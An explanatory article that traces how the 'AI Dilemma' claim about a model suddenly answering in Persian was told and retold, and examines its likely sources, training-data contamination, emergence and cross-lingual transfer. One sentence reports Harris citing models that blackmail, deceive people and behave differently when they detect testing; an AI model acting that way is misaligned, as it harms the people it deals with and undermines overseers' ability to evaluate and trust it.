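# The "AI Dilemma" claim that an AI model suddenly answered questions in Persian

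## What did Harris and Raskin say about Persian, and how has it been retold?

In March 2023, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the American nonprofit Center for Humane Technology, gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma" in San Francisco about the risks of artificial intelligence. Raskin told the audience that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had learned to answer questions in English. Once developers made the models big enough, he said, they also began to answer questions in Persian, and nobody knew why.

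In the talk, Raskin said that the models had "seen many different languages" and that developers had then trained them to answer questions only in English. He and Harris were claiming that a model could answer questions in Persian, a language it had seen, although nobody had trained it to do that task in Persian. Later retellings often make the stronger claim that the model had never been trained on Persian at all, and Harris's own wording has moved somewhat closer to that version.

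### The speakers and the occasion

Harris is a former design ethicist at Google and the main figure in *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary about social media. Raskin also works on the Earth Species Project, which uses AI to try to decode animal communication. Until 2023 their organisation had mostly campaigned about social media. In a March 2026 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Harris recalled that people inside the AI labs phoned in January 2023 to warn of a coming jump in capabilities, when he "wasn't really tracking" AI. He and Raskin then interviewed about a hundred people in the field and based a presentation on what they heard. He gave the same history a few weeks later on Sam Harris's podcast *Making Sense*, in an interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed. The Persian example is therefore a second-hand account, in a few spoken sentences,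 of something that people other than the two campaigners had found.

The talk was recorded on 9 March 2023. Its YouTube page, the Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), describes a private gathering of "leading technologists and decision-makers" shortly before OpenAI launched GPT-4, and gives 5 April 2023 as the publication date. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak introduced the speakers. They had also presented their slides to heads of institutions and large media organisations in New York and Washington, according to the talk's podcast page, the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma*. The recording has had 3.6 million views, according to a later page by the Center with the same title as the podcast page.

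### The passage, clause by clause

Two transcripts preserve the wording. The Singju Post attributes the Persian passage to Raskin. That attribution is likely but not certain, because the transcript's speaker labels contain an error shortly afterward, where two consecutive turns both carry his name. The other transcript, *The Ai Dilemma*, has no speaker labels and edits the speech in places, but it includes every clause of the passage in the same order. The largest difference is that the models train "using" the internet in one transcript and "on" it in the other.

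Raskin began: "you train these models on all of the internet". This is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. He had explained the method earlier in the talk. The training program takes a sentence, hides some of the words or the words that come next, and has the model guess them. After each guess it adjusts the model slightly so that the next guess will be better. Spelling, grammar and a good many facts come along as by-products, because they all help with guessing. They come along in whatever languages the documents happen to use. Nobody sits the model down for a course in Persian, or in English for that matter. ("All of the internet" is a speaker's shorthand for a very large amount of web text.)

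Raskin then said "so it's seen many different languages", a clause that most retellings leave out. He presented it as following directly from the first clause. He did not list the languages, but since the example ends with Persian, the natural reading is that Persian was among them.

The next clause, "but then you only train them to answer questions in English", sounds like a description of fine-tuning, which is later, smaller-scale training on chosen examples, such as instructions with good answers. A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Fine-tuning trains it to answer. In this clause, "only" restricts the fine-tuning to English, not the pretraining.

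The talk did not mention few-shot prompting, another way to get a model to do a task. A user puts a few worked examples into the model's input, such as three questions with their answers and then a fourth question without one, and the model continues the pattern without further training. Researchers who say informally that they "showed" a model how to answer questions may mean either fine-tuning or few-shot prompting, and a speaker relaying their results could easily mistake one for the other. Raskin's word "train" suggests fine-tuning, but it doesn't establish that the experiment behind his example involved any.

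Raskin then said twice, "You increase the model size." Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes. Harris had interrupted a moment earlier to ask what parameters were, and Raskin answered that they were essentially the number of "weights in a matrix". In comparisons of this kind, researchers usually train several models of different sizes separately and then give them all the same test. The apparent jump is the step from one size to the next on a graph, which doesn't require any single model to have suddenly started answering in Persian. Raskin's phrasing can mislead newcomers, who may picture one model growing until it gains the ability.

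Raskin said that at some size, "boom, it starts being able to do question and answers in Persian". He did not say which model he meant, how large it was, what test it was given or how well it did. A few lines earlier, he had introduced a chart of "two different models", GPT and one by Google, but he did not link either to the Persian result. He also did not say that the model spoke Persian fluently, and being able to do question answering could mean anything from giving excellent answers to scoring somewhat better than guessing.

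The passage ends with "No one knows why", but it is unclear what "why" refers to. It might mean that nobody could explain how a skill learned in English came to work in Persian, or that nobody could explain why the skill appeared at one model size and not at a smaller one. Answering the first question would not answer the second.

### Why the two versions are so far apart

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on many web pages, a small share of them in Persian. The Persian pages include sentences saying that Tehran is the capital of Iran, and many sentences that end in a question mark. The developer then fine-tunes the model on ten thousand English questions, each with a good English answer. Now a user asks, in Persian, what the capital of Iran is.

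The model could have learned both the words and the fact in pretraining. It would then still have to transfer the habit of answering questions from one language to another. Researchers use the term cross-lingual transfer for applying a skill in one language after learning it from examples in another. This is a real achievement, and a small model might fail at it. A person who reads Persian but has practised comprehension tests only in English faces roughly the same task when given a test in Persian, and it would not be surprising if that person passed.

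A model trained only on English text, with no Persian anywhere in it, could not learn to answer questions in Persian. The Persian word for water, for example, is *āb*. However large the model was and however well it handled grammar, it could not work that out, because the link between the sound and the thing is a convention among Persian speakers. The strong version of the claim is that a model answered Persian questions under these conditions, but Raskin's second clause rules that out for the models he was describing.

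### What the example did in the talk

Harris had introduced this part of the talk with a comparison to electricity. Pumping more current through a system does not make it "pop out some other emergent intelligence", he said, but large language models do something like that. Before the examples that followed, Raskin added that experts had told the two of them they did not understand how some capabilities had appeared in these models.

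Persian was the second of four examples in the talk. The first was arithmetic, which the speakers said models of increasing size fail at repeatedly until one succeeds, and "no one can actually predict when that'll happen". They then gave the Persian example, saying no one knew why it had happened. The third example was theory of mind, the ability to model what somebody else is thinking. The speakers said OpenAI's GPT models had none of it in 2018, the level of a four-year-old in 2020, and almost that of a nine-year-old by November 2022. They were alarmed that researchers had noticed this only the month before, although models with some of this ability had been out for two years. Harris finished with chemistry, saying that ChatGPT had turned out to be better at research chemistry than many systems built for the purpose, and that its makers had released it to over 100 million people without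 knowing this. He concluded that there is "no way to know" what else the models contain, a view he credited to AI researchers.

The Persian example adds fairly little to that sequence. If the weak version is right, it shows that developers got an ability they had not set out to train, which is a fair point and relevant to safety. It is not evidence that an ability lay hidden for years; the theory-of-mind example supports that part of the argument. It also fits the electricity comparison badly, because the Persian text was in the training data from the start, along with everything else.

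Harris offered one piece of outside support for the claim of ignorance. He quoted Jeff Dean, a senior AI leader at Google, as saying that there were "few compelling explanations" for emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. The speakers' source list includes the 2022 paper *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. Harris took the quote to show "that nobody knows". But Dean's wording allows for some compelling explanations, and the line Harris read out was about emergent abilities in general and did not mention Persian.

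### How the story changed

Harris told the story again three years later, on 2 April 2026, as the guest on Chris Williamson's podcast *Modern Wisdom*. According to the transcript in The Singju Post (2026), he said that AI developers grow "a digital brain" without knowing what it will be able to do. He gave "a famous example" in which developers train a model on the internet, it answers questions in English, and "suddenly it learns how to answer questions in Farsi" (the Persian name for Persian), adding that "no one taught it that language".

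Harris no longer said that the model had seen many languages, or that its makers had trained it to answer questions only in English. His new sentence about teaching brings the story closer to the strong version, because it implies that nobody taught the model the language, whereas Raskin had said that nobody taught it the task. However, Harris had just been speaking of capabilities "that we didn't intentionally teach it", and in that sense nobody teaches a model any language during pretraining. He also still mentioned the internet, which contains Persian. Listeners who know how pretraining works can infer that the model had seen Persian text, but most will think it picked up the language without having seen any.

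One summary of that interview resolved its ambiguity incorrectly. Shortform's *AI Expert Warns* (2026), a page from a service that condenses books and podcasts, describes language models "trained only in English" answering questions in Farsi. Harris did not say that when he told the story. The page also contradicts itself, because the same paragraph says models learn from the entire internet, and a later note credits their skill to "vast multilingual data".

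The retelling furthest from Raskin's example is in an undated issue of the newsletter 10x better with AI. It claims that "Google's AI" suddenly spoke fluent Persian and wrote poetry in it, "despite never being trained on the language". Raskin's example didn't mention Google, fluency or poetry. Google's name may well have come from a separate story about a Google model and Bengali, which aired on American television in April 2023. The newsletter attributes the model's Persian to cross-lingual transfer, which it compares to understanding a little Spanish because one knows French. That comparison might explain guessing a few words in a closely related language, but it doesn't explain writing poetry.

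| Date | Teller | What the model had seen | What became of the English-only clause | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2023 | Raskin, in the talk | "All of the internet", with "many different languages" | Present: it limits the question-answering training | Weak |
| 2 April 2026 | Harris, on *Modern Wisdom* | The internet; "many different languages" dropped | Dropped: the model simply answers in English | Unclear, leaning strong |
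| 2026 | Shortform | The entire internet, and yet "only" English | Changed: it now limits all the training | Strong |
| Undated | 10x better with AI | Anything but Persian | Dropped | Strong |

In 2023, the word "only" applied to the question answering. Harris left it out of his 2026 telling, and when it reappeared in the Shortform summary, it applied to the training as a whole. Moving that one word is enough to turn the weak version of the claim into the strong one, and somebody condensing an hour of talk could do it without noticing.

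Harris's argument that AI is unpredictable does not depend on the Persian story. When he discussed the subject on The Great Simplification in March 2026, he cited models that blackmail and deceive people in certain test situations, and that behave differently when they can tell someone is testing them.

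## Which research probably lay behind the claim?

Two papers from 2022 each match only part of what Raskin said about Persian. One is a survey, mostly by Google researchers, that includes a graph of how models of different sizes scored on a Persian test. The other is OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that learned to follow instructions from examples almost entirely in English. Harris and Raskin named no study for the example, so the link to either paper is an inference, though a strong one for the survey.

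### What the speakers cited

The Center for Humane Technology published a list of citations under the video of the talk. It includes the survey but not the InstructGPT paper. The sources aren't matched to passages, but they follow the order of the talk fairly closely. The survey is listed between an article on theory of mind and a paper on chemistry, and Harris read out the sentence about "few compelling explanations" between those two topics. The Persian example came before theory of mind, so the survey was probably listed to support the quotation. The Center's podcast page for *The AI Dilemma* has some recommended reading, none of it about Persian.

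Harris credited the quotation to Jeff Dean, the fifteenth of the survey's sixteen authors. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) ends the sentence with "in the way they do", which the talk left out. The full sentence is about why scores follow a particular pattern, in which small models do no better than guessing and larger ones do much better. Without the last words, it sounds more like an admission that nobody can explain why the abilities exist at all.

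A figure in the same paper is better evidence of a link. The first of its eight graphs shows arithmetic, and the fourth shows question answering in Persian. Raskin's first two examples were the same, in the same order, and came just after his chart of GPT and a Google model. Wei and colleagues also discuss two models when they describe the arithmetic graph, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA. Persian would be an odd choice for an audience in San Francisco unless it came from the graph. It would be quite a coincidence if the speakers had cited this paper but taken the same two examples from somewhere else.

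### The Persian test

Wei and colleagues collected results from earlier work. Their Persian scores come from Google's BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Its task list describes the Persian test as "Answer multiple-choice questions in Persian". A second test, of reading comprehension, comes from the same Persian source but has free-text answers. Wei and colleagues call the task on their Persian graph a classification task, which fits the multiple-choice test.

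That source is ParsiNLU, a set of language tests for Persian. Khashabi, Cohan and colleagues (2020), in *PARSINLU*, assembled 2,460 multiple-choice questions, largely from scanned Iranian exam papers. Of these, 834 are about literature, 949 about common knowledge and 677 about mathematics and logic. Some are easy, such as which continent is the largest. Others would trouble a good many native speakers. The literature questions come from fifteen years of university entrance exams, and one of the published samples gives a verse of poetry and asks which of four others is closest to it in meaning. In a mathematics sample, a carpenter makes a chair a day and his apprentice makes one every three days, and the question is how long they need for twelve chairs together. (The answer is nine days.)

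On the project page, *ParsiNLU*, the same researchers describe the task as picking the right answer from three to five candidates. The average is four, so guessing would get about 25% right.

The questions come with no passage to read, so a model has to know the answer already or work it out. It could understand every word of the carpenter question and still get the sum wrong, so a score near 25% doesn't show that it can't read Persian. The model also only has to choose from the answers given, so a higher score doesn't show that it can write Persian.

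Nobody fine-tuned the models for the task, but each prompt included two solved questions, a method called few-shot prompting. Few-shot examples come from the task itself, so these questions were in Persian. This differs greatly from Raskin's account, in which the model was trained only on English.

### What the survey found

GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and LaMDA, with 137 billion, scored close to chance. PaLM, a later Google model, did better than chance at 62 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues conclude that answering questions in Persian needed both PaLM's training data and a model of that size. They plot the scores on a graph without printing the percentages, and describe PaLM's result only as above random.

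So a smaller model passed where two larger ones had failed. It had also taken less computing power to train, slightly less than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. Raskin's explanation, "You increase the model size", is therefore at best partial. PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), against 300 billion for GPT-3, and the authors suggest that its larger share of multilingual text and computer code, compared with LaMDA's, may have helped. They also mention differences in the models' design. Testing each difference separately would have meant training more models of this size, which they considered too expensive.

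A co-author discussed this pattern in a recorded Stanford lecture, *Emergent Abilities and Scaling in LLMs*, using a BIG-Bench task that the lecturer didn't name. The lecturer said the "running hypothesis" was that better training data accounted for much of PaLM's advantage over LaMDA.

More Persian text probably doesn't explain all of that advantage. In an appendix, Wei and colleagues list fourteen tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance and the two larger models did not. One is the Persian questions, but most of the others are in English, including a test of spotting anachronisms and reading questions from the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. PaLM seems to have been a better model in general, which would also raise its score on an exam that mixes Persian with poetry, general knowledge and arithmetic.

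The evidence for a sudden jump is thin. PaLM came in three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and the second is almost eight times the size of the first. If Google had trained versions with 20 and 40 billion parameters, their scores might have risen gradually, or they might have stayed flat until close to 62 billion. Three sizes are too few to tell. The survey covers many more sizes of the other two models, eight of GPT-3 and thirteen of LaMDA, but those models had different training data, so a long flat stretch in their scores is weak evidence of how PaLM's would have risen.

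Results in Persian also varied from test to test. Two of the authors sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand according to how scores changed with model size, a method they acknowledged was partly subjective. They put both ParsiNLU tasks in the group where only PaLM beat chance. They put a third Persian task, on the meaning of idioms, in a group where models beat chance but size made no consistent difference. This suggests that some models below 62 billion parameters could already do something with Persian, rather than the ability appearing all at once at that size. However, models can also beat chance on a multiple-choice test by using clues in the wording of the options.

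Results varied across other languages. Scores on Hindi question answering rose smoothly with model size, so a speaker who had picked Hindi from the same lists would have had a much less striking example. Scores on matching Swedish proverbs to German ones also rose smoothly. The ability to match Swahili proverbs to English ones emerged in GPT-3 or LaMDA, earlier than the ability to answer the Persian questions. On riddles in Kannada, a language of southern India, no model did better than chance. These tests differ in difficulty and format as well as in language, so they can't be used to rank the languages.

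The survey is inconsistent about Persian. Its main text says that GPT-3 and LaMDA improved sharply at arithmetic at 13 billion and 68 billion parameters, and that similar behaviour occurs "at around the same model scale" for other tasks, including Persian question answering. The appendices contradict this by listing the Persian task as one on which neither model made progress, and a later remark about PaLM's data contradicts it too. The appendices are more specific and more reliable. But someone who read only the earlier passage would think that GPT and a Google model had gained Persian simply because they grew, which is close to what Raskin told his audience.

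### Instructions in English

The InstructGPT paper, unlike the survey, has something that corresponds to training a model on a task in English alone. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned GPT-3, which was already pretrained, to do what users asked. About forty contractors wrote good responses to sample requests, and the researchers trained the model to imitate those responses. The contractors then ranked several of the model's responses to the same request. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model to predict which responses people would prefer, and used its scores to improve the first.

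The requests covered question answering, summarising, conversation and other tasks, and over 96% of the text was in English. The first stage used about 13,000 requests, so if the share was the same there, as many as 500 of them may have been in other languages. Saying "only" in English is therefore a slight exaggeration, but a forgivable one in a talk.

Ouyang and colleagues found that the resulting model "sometimes follows instructions in different languages", although such instructions were very rare in its fine-tuning. It also answered questions about code, which were rare as well. They took this as a sign that the model had learned something general about following instructions. Their evidence was informal. It came from what they call qualitative probing, which means trying prompts and looking at the responses, and "sometimes" does not specify how often the model succeeded. The paper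 has no Persian scores.

The paper also doesn't report a model size at which the other languages appear. OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. In the paper's best-known result, people preferred the responses of the smallest InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, even though GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

Jan Leike, one of the paper's authors and a leader of the OpenAI team behind it, tweeted about the finding in February 2023, a little over three weeks before the talk on 9 March. He wrote that the models had learned to follow instructions in other languages although OpenAI had trained them almost exclusively on English. "We still don't know why", he added, and he wished someone would figure it out.

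Harris and Raskin could easily have seen Leike's tweet. According to the transcript *The Ai Dilemma*, one of them said during the talk that they missed important developments unless they checked Twitter a couple of times a day. Their citation list includes two tweets, but not Leike's, so this shows only that they had the opportunity to see it.

### How well each source fits

| Element of Raskin's example | Wei and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues, with Leike's tweet |
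|---|---|---|
| The language is Persian | Yes | No Persian scores |
| The ability appears in larger models | Yes, between two sizes of PaLM | Not shown for other languages |
| Training on the task was only in English | No task training, and two Persian examples in each prompt | Nearly: over 96% English |
| The cause is unknown | "Few compelling explanations", about emergent abilities in general | "We still don't know why", about other languages in particular |

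The simplest explanation for all four elements is that the speakers, or somebody they talked to, merged the two findings. Both were about language models doing unexpectedly well in a language other than English, and in both cases a prominent researcher admitted ignorance. People preparing a talk quickly could well have mistaken them for one result. Merging them would also explain the phrase "No one knows why", which is much closer to Leike's words than to the survey's.

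The evidence is stronger for the survey than for InstructGPT. The survey is on the citation list, Harris quoted from it, and its figure includes both arithmetic and Persian, so it very probably supplied the Persian example. The only evidence for InstructGPT is its resemblance to the claim and its timing. Raskin may have used the survey alone and added the English-only training himself, perhaps because he mistook the solved questions in the prompt for training and assumed they were in English. It is also possible that a researcher at one of the labs described an unpublished experiment with all four elements, but nothing in the talk or its citations suggests this.

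If the two findings were merged, Raskin's example describes an experiment that neither team ran. That experiment would require pretraining models of several sizes on the same multilingual text, fine-tuning each to answer questions in English only, and then testing them on Persian questions with no Persian examples in the prompt. The survey covers models of different sizes, but without the English-only fine-tuning. The InstructGPT paper describes something close to that fine-tuning but includes no Persian test.

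If Raskin merged the two sources, that would also explain why it is unclear what his "why" refers to, since Leike was asking about the transfer from English and Wei and colleagues were asking about the effect of model size.

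## Had the models seen Persian, and is the ability still unexplained?

The models had been trained on some Persian text. PaLM, the only model in Wei and colleagues' survey that beat chance on the Persian test, had about eight million Persian passages in its training data. Even GPT-3's training data, which was overwhelmingly English, included some Persian. This rules out the strong version of the claim, that a model answered questions in a language it had never been trained on.

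That leaves two things Raskin could have meant by "why": the transfer from English and the effect of model size. Researchers now know a fair amount about the transfer but rather less about the effect of size.

### How much Persian was in the training data

Persian is a common language on the web. According to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026), it was the main language of 0.70% of the pages in a 2026 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Arabic accounted for 0.65% and English for 40.6%. The snapshot is too recent to have been used to train the models of 2022, but it gives a rough idea of the proportions. A developer who collects web pages in bulk will collect Persian ones unless someone filters them out.

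*Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) looked for 44 languages other than English in PaLM's training data and found 8,106,752 passages written only in Persian. A passage is a document or a piece of one, up to 2,048 tokens long. Persian ranked thirteenth of the 44, just behind Vietnamese and far ahead of Hindi. Another 145,498 passages mixed Persian with English, and 31,685 passages contained at least one sentence together with its translation.

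GPT-3 had much less Persian in its training data. A table in *Beyond English* (2025) lists 17 million Persian tokens, or 0.00856% of the data, and 181 billion English tokens, more than ten thousand times as many.

*On the Multilingual Capabilities of Very Large-Scale English Language Models* (2021) treats OpenAI's language statistics as word counts. On that reading, Persian's small share of the enormous collection was 17 million words, which would fill about 170 novels of ordinary length. Someone reading at a normal pace for eight hours a day would need almost five months to finish them.

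PaLM's training data must have contained many times more Persian than GPT-3's, even though PaLM's Persian is counted in passages and GPT-3's in tokens. If PaLM's eight million passages held only 17 million tokens, the GPT-3 total, they would average about two tokens each, and real passages are much longer.

That may be part of why PaLM beat chance on the Persian test and GPT-3 didn't. Some exposure to a language is necessary, but 170 novels' worth may not be enough for a university entrance exam.

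### Collections that were supposed to be English

The strong version might still hold for another model whose makers had tried to use only English. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) checked six text collections that developers commonly used to train such models. They ran a program that guesses the language of each line and counted the lines it labelled as non-English with reasonable confidence.

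Every collection contained non-English text, from about 300,000 tokens in a set of books to an estimated 406 million in C4, a large collection of web pages. C4's makers had used a language filter to remove such text, and the non-English text that remained made up a fraction of one percent of the collection.

In the first 14% of C4, the program found about 669,000 Persian tokens. If the rest is similar, the full collection has nearly five million. To check for mistakes, Blevins and Zettlemoyer read a sample of 200 flagged lines from each collection. They found four errors in the C4 sample and 77 in the sample from a collection of stories, many of them scraps of English dialogue, so the estimates for the less web-like collections are less reliable.

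They also tested whether the non-English text left in the training data improved the models' performance. Across some fifty languages, the English model RoBERTa tended to label parts of speech better in languages it had seen more of. For the larger RoBERTa the correlation was 0.67, where 1 would mean that the languages ranked in the same order on both measures. Similarity to English mattered less. So at least some of the skill in other languages that had looked like transfer from English alone came from training on text in those languages.

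Their Persian results limit how far this can be taken, because they show that a model can have Persian in its training data and still be nearly useless in Persian. RoBERTa's data had only about 37,000 Persian tokens, roughly the length of a novella. When the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, it labelled 68% of Persian words correctly. A rule that gives each word its most common label got 92%, and a model trained on many languages got 96%. T5, the model trained on C4, was in a worse position because its vocabulary covered Persian script so badly that it turned 42% of Persian tokens into a placeholder for "unknown".

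Blevins and Zettlemoyer conclude that no model pretrained at scale is truly monolingual. The decisive comparison would have been a model trained on text verified to be entirely English, but they didn't train one because they thought it almost impossible to produce enough of that text. The experiment needed to test the strong version of the claim on a large web-trained model would therefore be very hard to set up.

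### Whether the ability appeared suddenly

A score can jump while the skill behind it improves steadily. Suppose that a correct answer is ten words long, and that a test gives one point if all ten words are right and nothing otherwise. For simplicity, suppose also that the model's chance of getting a word right is the same for every word and doesn't depend on the others. Then the chance of a point is that number multiplied by itself ten times:

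| Chance of getting each word right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting all ten right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 11% | 35% |

The top row rises by the same amount at each step, but on a graph of the bottom row, the first three models would look like failures and the last would look like a breakthrough.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), which came out some weeks after the talk, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that such jumps come from the researcher's choice of score. They showed that arithmetic scores for GPT-3 models jumped under all-or-nothing marking, but rose smoothly when the marking took account of how far off an answer was.

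An appendix to the survey that Harris quoted already contained part of the evidence. Wei and colleagues took six tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped and measured prediction error, which depends on how much probability a model gives to the right answer. If two models both answer wrongly, but one gave the right answer a 20% probability and the other 1%, the first has the smaller error. On all six tasks the error fell as models grew, even among models below about 27 billion parameters, whose scores were still near the level of random guessing.

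Persian was almost certainly not one of the six tasks, because Wei and colleagues chose tasks that had emerged in LaMDA, and they list the Persian test as emerging only in PaLM. So the survey has no curve showing that PaLM was improving at Persian before its score rose.

The ten-word example also doesn't apply to the Persian test, which was multiple choice. Wei and colleagues accept that harsh marking can disguise gradual progress, but call this "at best an incomplete explanation", since jumps also occur on tasks where a model only has to pick an option. They cite the Persian graph as one example.

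Multiple-choice marking is also all-or-nothing. Suppose three models of increasing size answer a question with four options, giving the right one a probability of 10%, 30% and 36%, while the most tempting wrong option stays at 34%. The rise from 10% to 30% leaves the score at zero because the wrong option is still more likely, and the smaller rise to 36% brings full marks. Schaeffer and colleagues list multiple-choice marking as one of the scores that produce apparent jumps, and they found that LaMDA's jumps disappeared when they used a score based on probabilities.

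This explanation works well for a single question but less well for a whole exam. Some questions are easier than others, so models in a family should start getting them right at different sizes, and the total score should rise gradually. For the total to jump, many questions would have to go from wrong to right within the same range of sizes. That could plausibly have happened with PaLM, because the gap between 8 and 62 billion parameters is wide enough for many questions to have changed one by one.

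The appendix also has evidence for the other side. On the three of the six tasks that were multiple-choice, the models' error fell for the wrong options as well as the right one. Larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities, which lowers the average error whether or not they can tell the options apart. The error for right and wrong options diverged only at a certain model size, where the scores also rose. Falling error in small models is therefore weak evidence that they are getting better at choosing. Wei and colleagues also re-marked three tasks with written answers, using scores that give partial credit, and the jumps remained.

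Neither side's evidence settles whether the PaLM models' ability to answer questions in Persian improved suddenly. Settling that would require the probabilities each model gave to each option, and preferably a few more models of intermediate size. "Boom" is a fair description of the graph, but the models may have learned more gradually than it suggests.

Part of the dispute is over what "emergent" means. Wei and colleagues use it for abilities whose scores stay flat and then rise. *Emergence* (McKenzie 2025, revised July 2026), a review that covers fields from physics to sociology, calls a property of a system emergent if the system's individual parts lack it, as water is wet although a single molecule is not. McKenzie says that people associate emergence with discontinuity and unpredictability, among other features, but that neither has been shown to be necessary. By that definition, the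 ability to answer questions in Persian could have developed gradually and still be emergent. The alarm in the talk depended on the narrower meaning, since gradual improvement would have given developers some warning.

### How a skill learned in English can work in Persian

A language model uses the same parameters to process text in every language, and it has separate parts for different languages only if training happens to produce them. The model turns each word into a long list of numbers, which successive layers adjust based on the surrounding words. In the pretraining text, the Persian word for a capital city, *pāytakht*, appears near the names of countries and cities, much as "capital" does in English. A model that can use the same calculations for both words needs fewer parameters to make the same predictions, so training tends to favour shared calculations.

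Suppose a developer then fine-tunes the model to answer English questions, which adjusts its parameters. If the part of the model that recognizes questions about capitals also responds to Persian, the adjustment will change how the model answers Persian questions too, even without any Persian examples. The less the model's processing of the two languages overlaps, the less the fine-tuning will help with Persian.

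Researchers had observed this transfer before the talk. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022), Muennighoff, Wang, Sutawika and colleagues fine-tuned multilingual models on tasks in English and tested them on tasks in other languages. The models improved in languages that had appeared only in their pretraining data, and improved further when other languages were added to the fine-tuning. This general pattern is close to the weak version of Raskin's claim, though it is not a result about Persian. The researchers conjectured that the models had learned skills not tied to a particular task or language, but their experiment measured only the models' outputs and could not show how the models produced them.

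*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a search inside Claude 3.5 Haiku for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. When the researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same features were active each time, including ones for smallness and for opposites. Other features kept track of which language to answer in. When the researchers replaced the activity for "opposite" with activity for "synonym", the model gave synonyms instead in all three languages. This is much better evidence than the overlap alone, because it shows that the model was using the shared features to produce its answers.

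They also found that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. If this pattern holds generally, it would help explain why larger models are better at transferring a skill from one language to another. But the comparison covers only two models, neither of them PaLM, and it doesn't imply a sudden jump at any particular size.

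Text that contains two languages probably helps a model learn how they correspond. Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM with and without the translation pairs they had detected. They scored the models' translations on BLEU, a standard 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. Without the pairs, models with 1 billion parameters lost an average of 7.4 points when translating into English from the best-represented languages. Models with 8 billion parameters lost closer to 2 or 3 points. The larger models therefore depended less on the translation pairs, perhaps because they could learn how the languages correspond from ordinary text. However, these figures measure translation rather than question answering, and they don't cover Persian, which was not in the best-represented group.

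### Which part of "No one knows why" was fair

Nobody in March 2023 needed to be puzzled that large models knew some Persian, since they had read it.

Raskin's claim is better supported if he meant the transfer from English. Muennighoff and colleagues had offered only a conjecture about the reason, and Leike's tweet shows that he still considered the question open. Anthropic's work has since let researchers observe and manipulate the conjectured mechanism, in at least one model and for simple concepts. That work doesn't trace how fine-tuning in English affects the features that Persian shares with English, which is the step needed to explain the example.

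On model size, "no one knows" was slightly too strong. Wei and colleagues offer a sensible partial explanation: a model that has to answer factual questions without looking anything up needs enough parameters to store the facts. The Persian exam asked such questions, so it is no surprise that a small model failed it. But this doesn't explain why the threshold lies somewhere between 8 and 62 billion parameters, and Wei and colleagues say that their analysis of prediction error could not have been used to predict where a jump would come.

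## How does Google's Bengali story compare?

On 16 April 2023, a little over five weeks after the talk, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* aired a similar story about Bengali, the main language of Bangladesh. It reported that a Google model had adapted to a language that "it was not trained to know". But Google had trained the model on Bengali text, as a spokesman confirmed when a reporter asked. Google's defence was that nobody had trained the model to translate or to answer questions. That is the weak version of the claim, and it is very close to what Raskin had said about Persian.

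### The demonstration in 2022

The model was PaLM, which also beat chance on the Persian test in Wei and colleagues' survey. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had demonstrated its Bengali in his keynote at the company's developer conference in May 2022 (Pichai, 2022). He gave PaLM two sample questions in Bengali, each with an answer in both Bengali and English, and then asked it new ones. PaLM correctly named the national song of Bangladesh. Pichai said this was "not that surprising", because one would expect that information to exist in Bengali, which only makes sense as an explanation if PaLM had been trained on Bengali text. He then asked about popular pizza toppings in New York, a subject probably covered much less in Bengali, and PaLM answered that in Bengali too.

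He said he was impressed that PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English" and that nobody had explicitly taught it to answer questions or translate. The second point is the weak version, but the first is a separate factual claim that PaLM's training data contained no Bengali translation pairs.

Pichai may have been thinking of a different system. Earlier in the keynote he had announced that Google Translate was adding 24 languages, using a model that learned to translate them without seeing any direct translations. In *Understanding the world through language*, a post on Google's blog, Ghahramani (2022) discussed both systems but described only the Translate model as learning without direct translations. He also claimed that PaLM could answer questions "in new languages with very little additional training data". If that refers to the Bengali demonstration, it is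 misleading, because Bengali was not new to PaLM and the two sample questions were few-shot examples in the prompt, not training data.

### Who said what on *60 Minutes*

The correspondent, Scott Pelley, introduced the example as one of AI systems "teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". According to CBS News' transcript, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, he said a Google program had adapted on its own after someone prompted it in "the language of Bangladesh, which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, then said that after "very few amounts of prompting in Bengali" the program "can now translate all of Bengali". Pichai added that people in the field call part of this a "black box", which they don't fully understand.

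Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript* labels narration and conversation separately, and it puts Pelley's sentence in the narration. So viewers never heard Pelley put the claim to either executive, and neither executive made the claim himself on air. Viewers also didn't hear the question that prompted Pichai's remark about the black box, and that question may have had nothing to do with Bengali. But the editing made it sound as though both men were confirming Pelley's claim.

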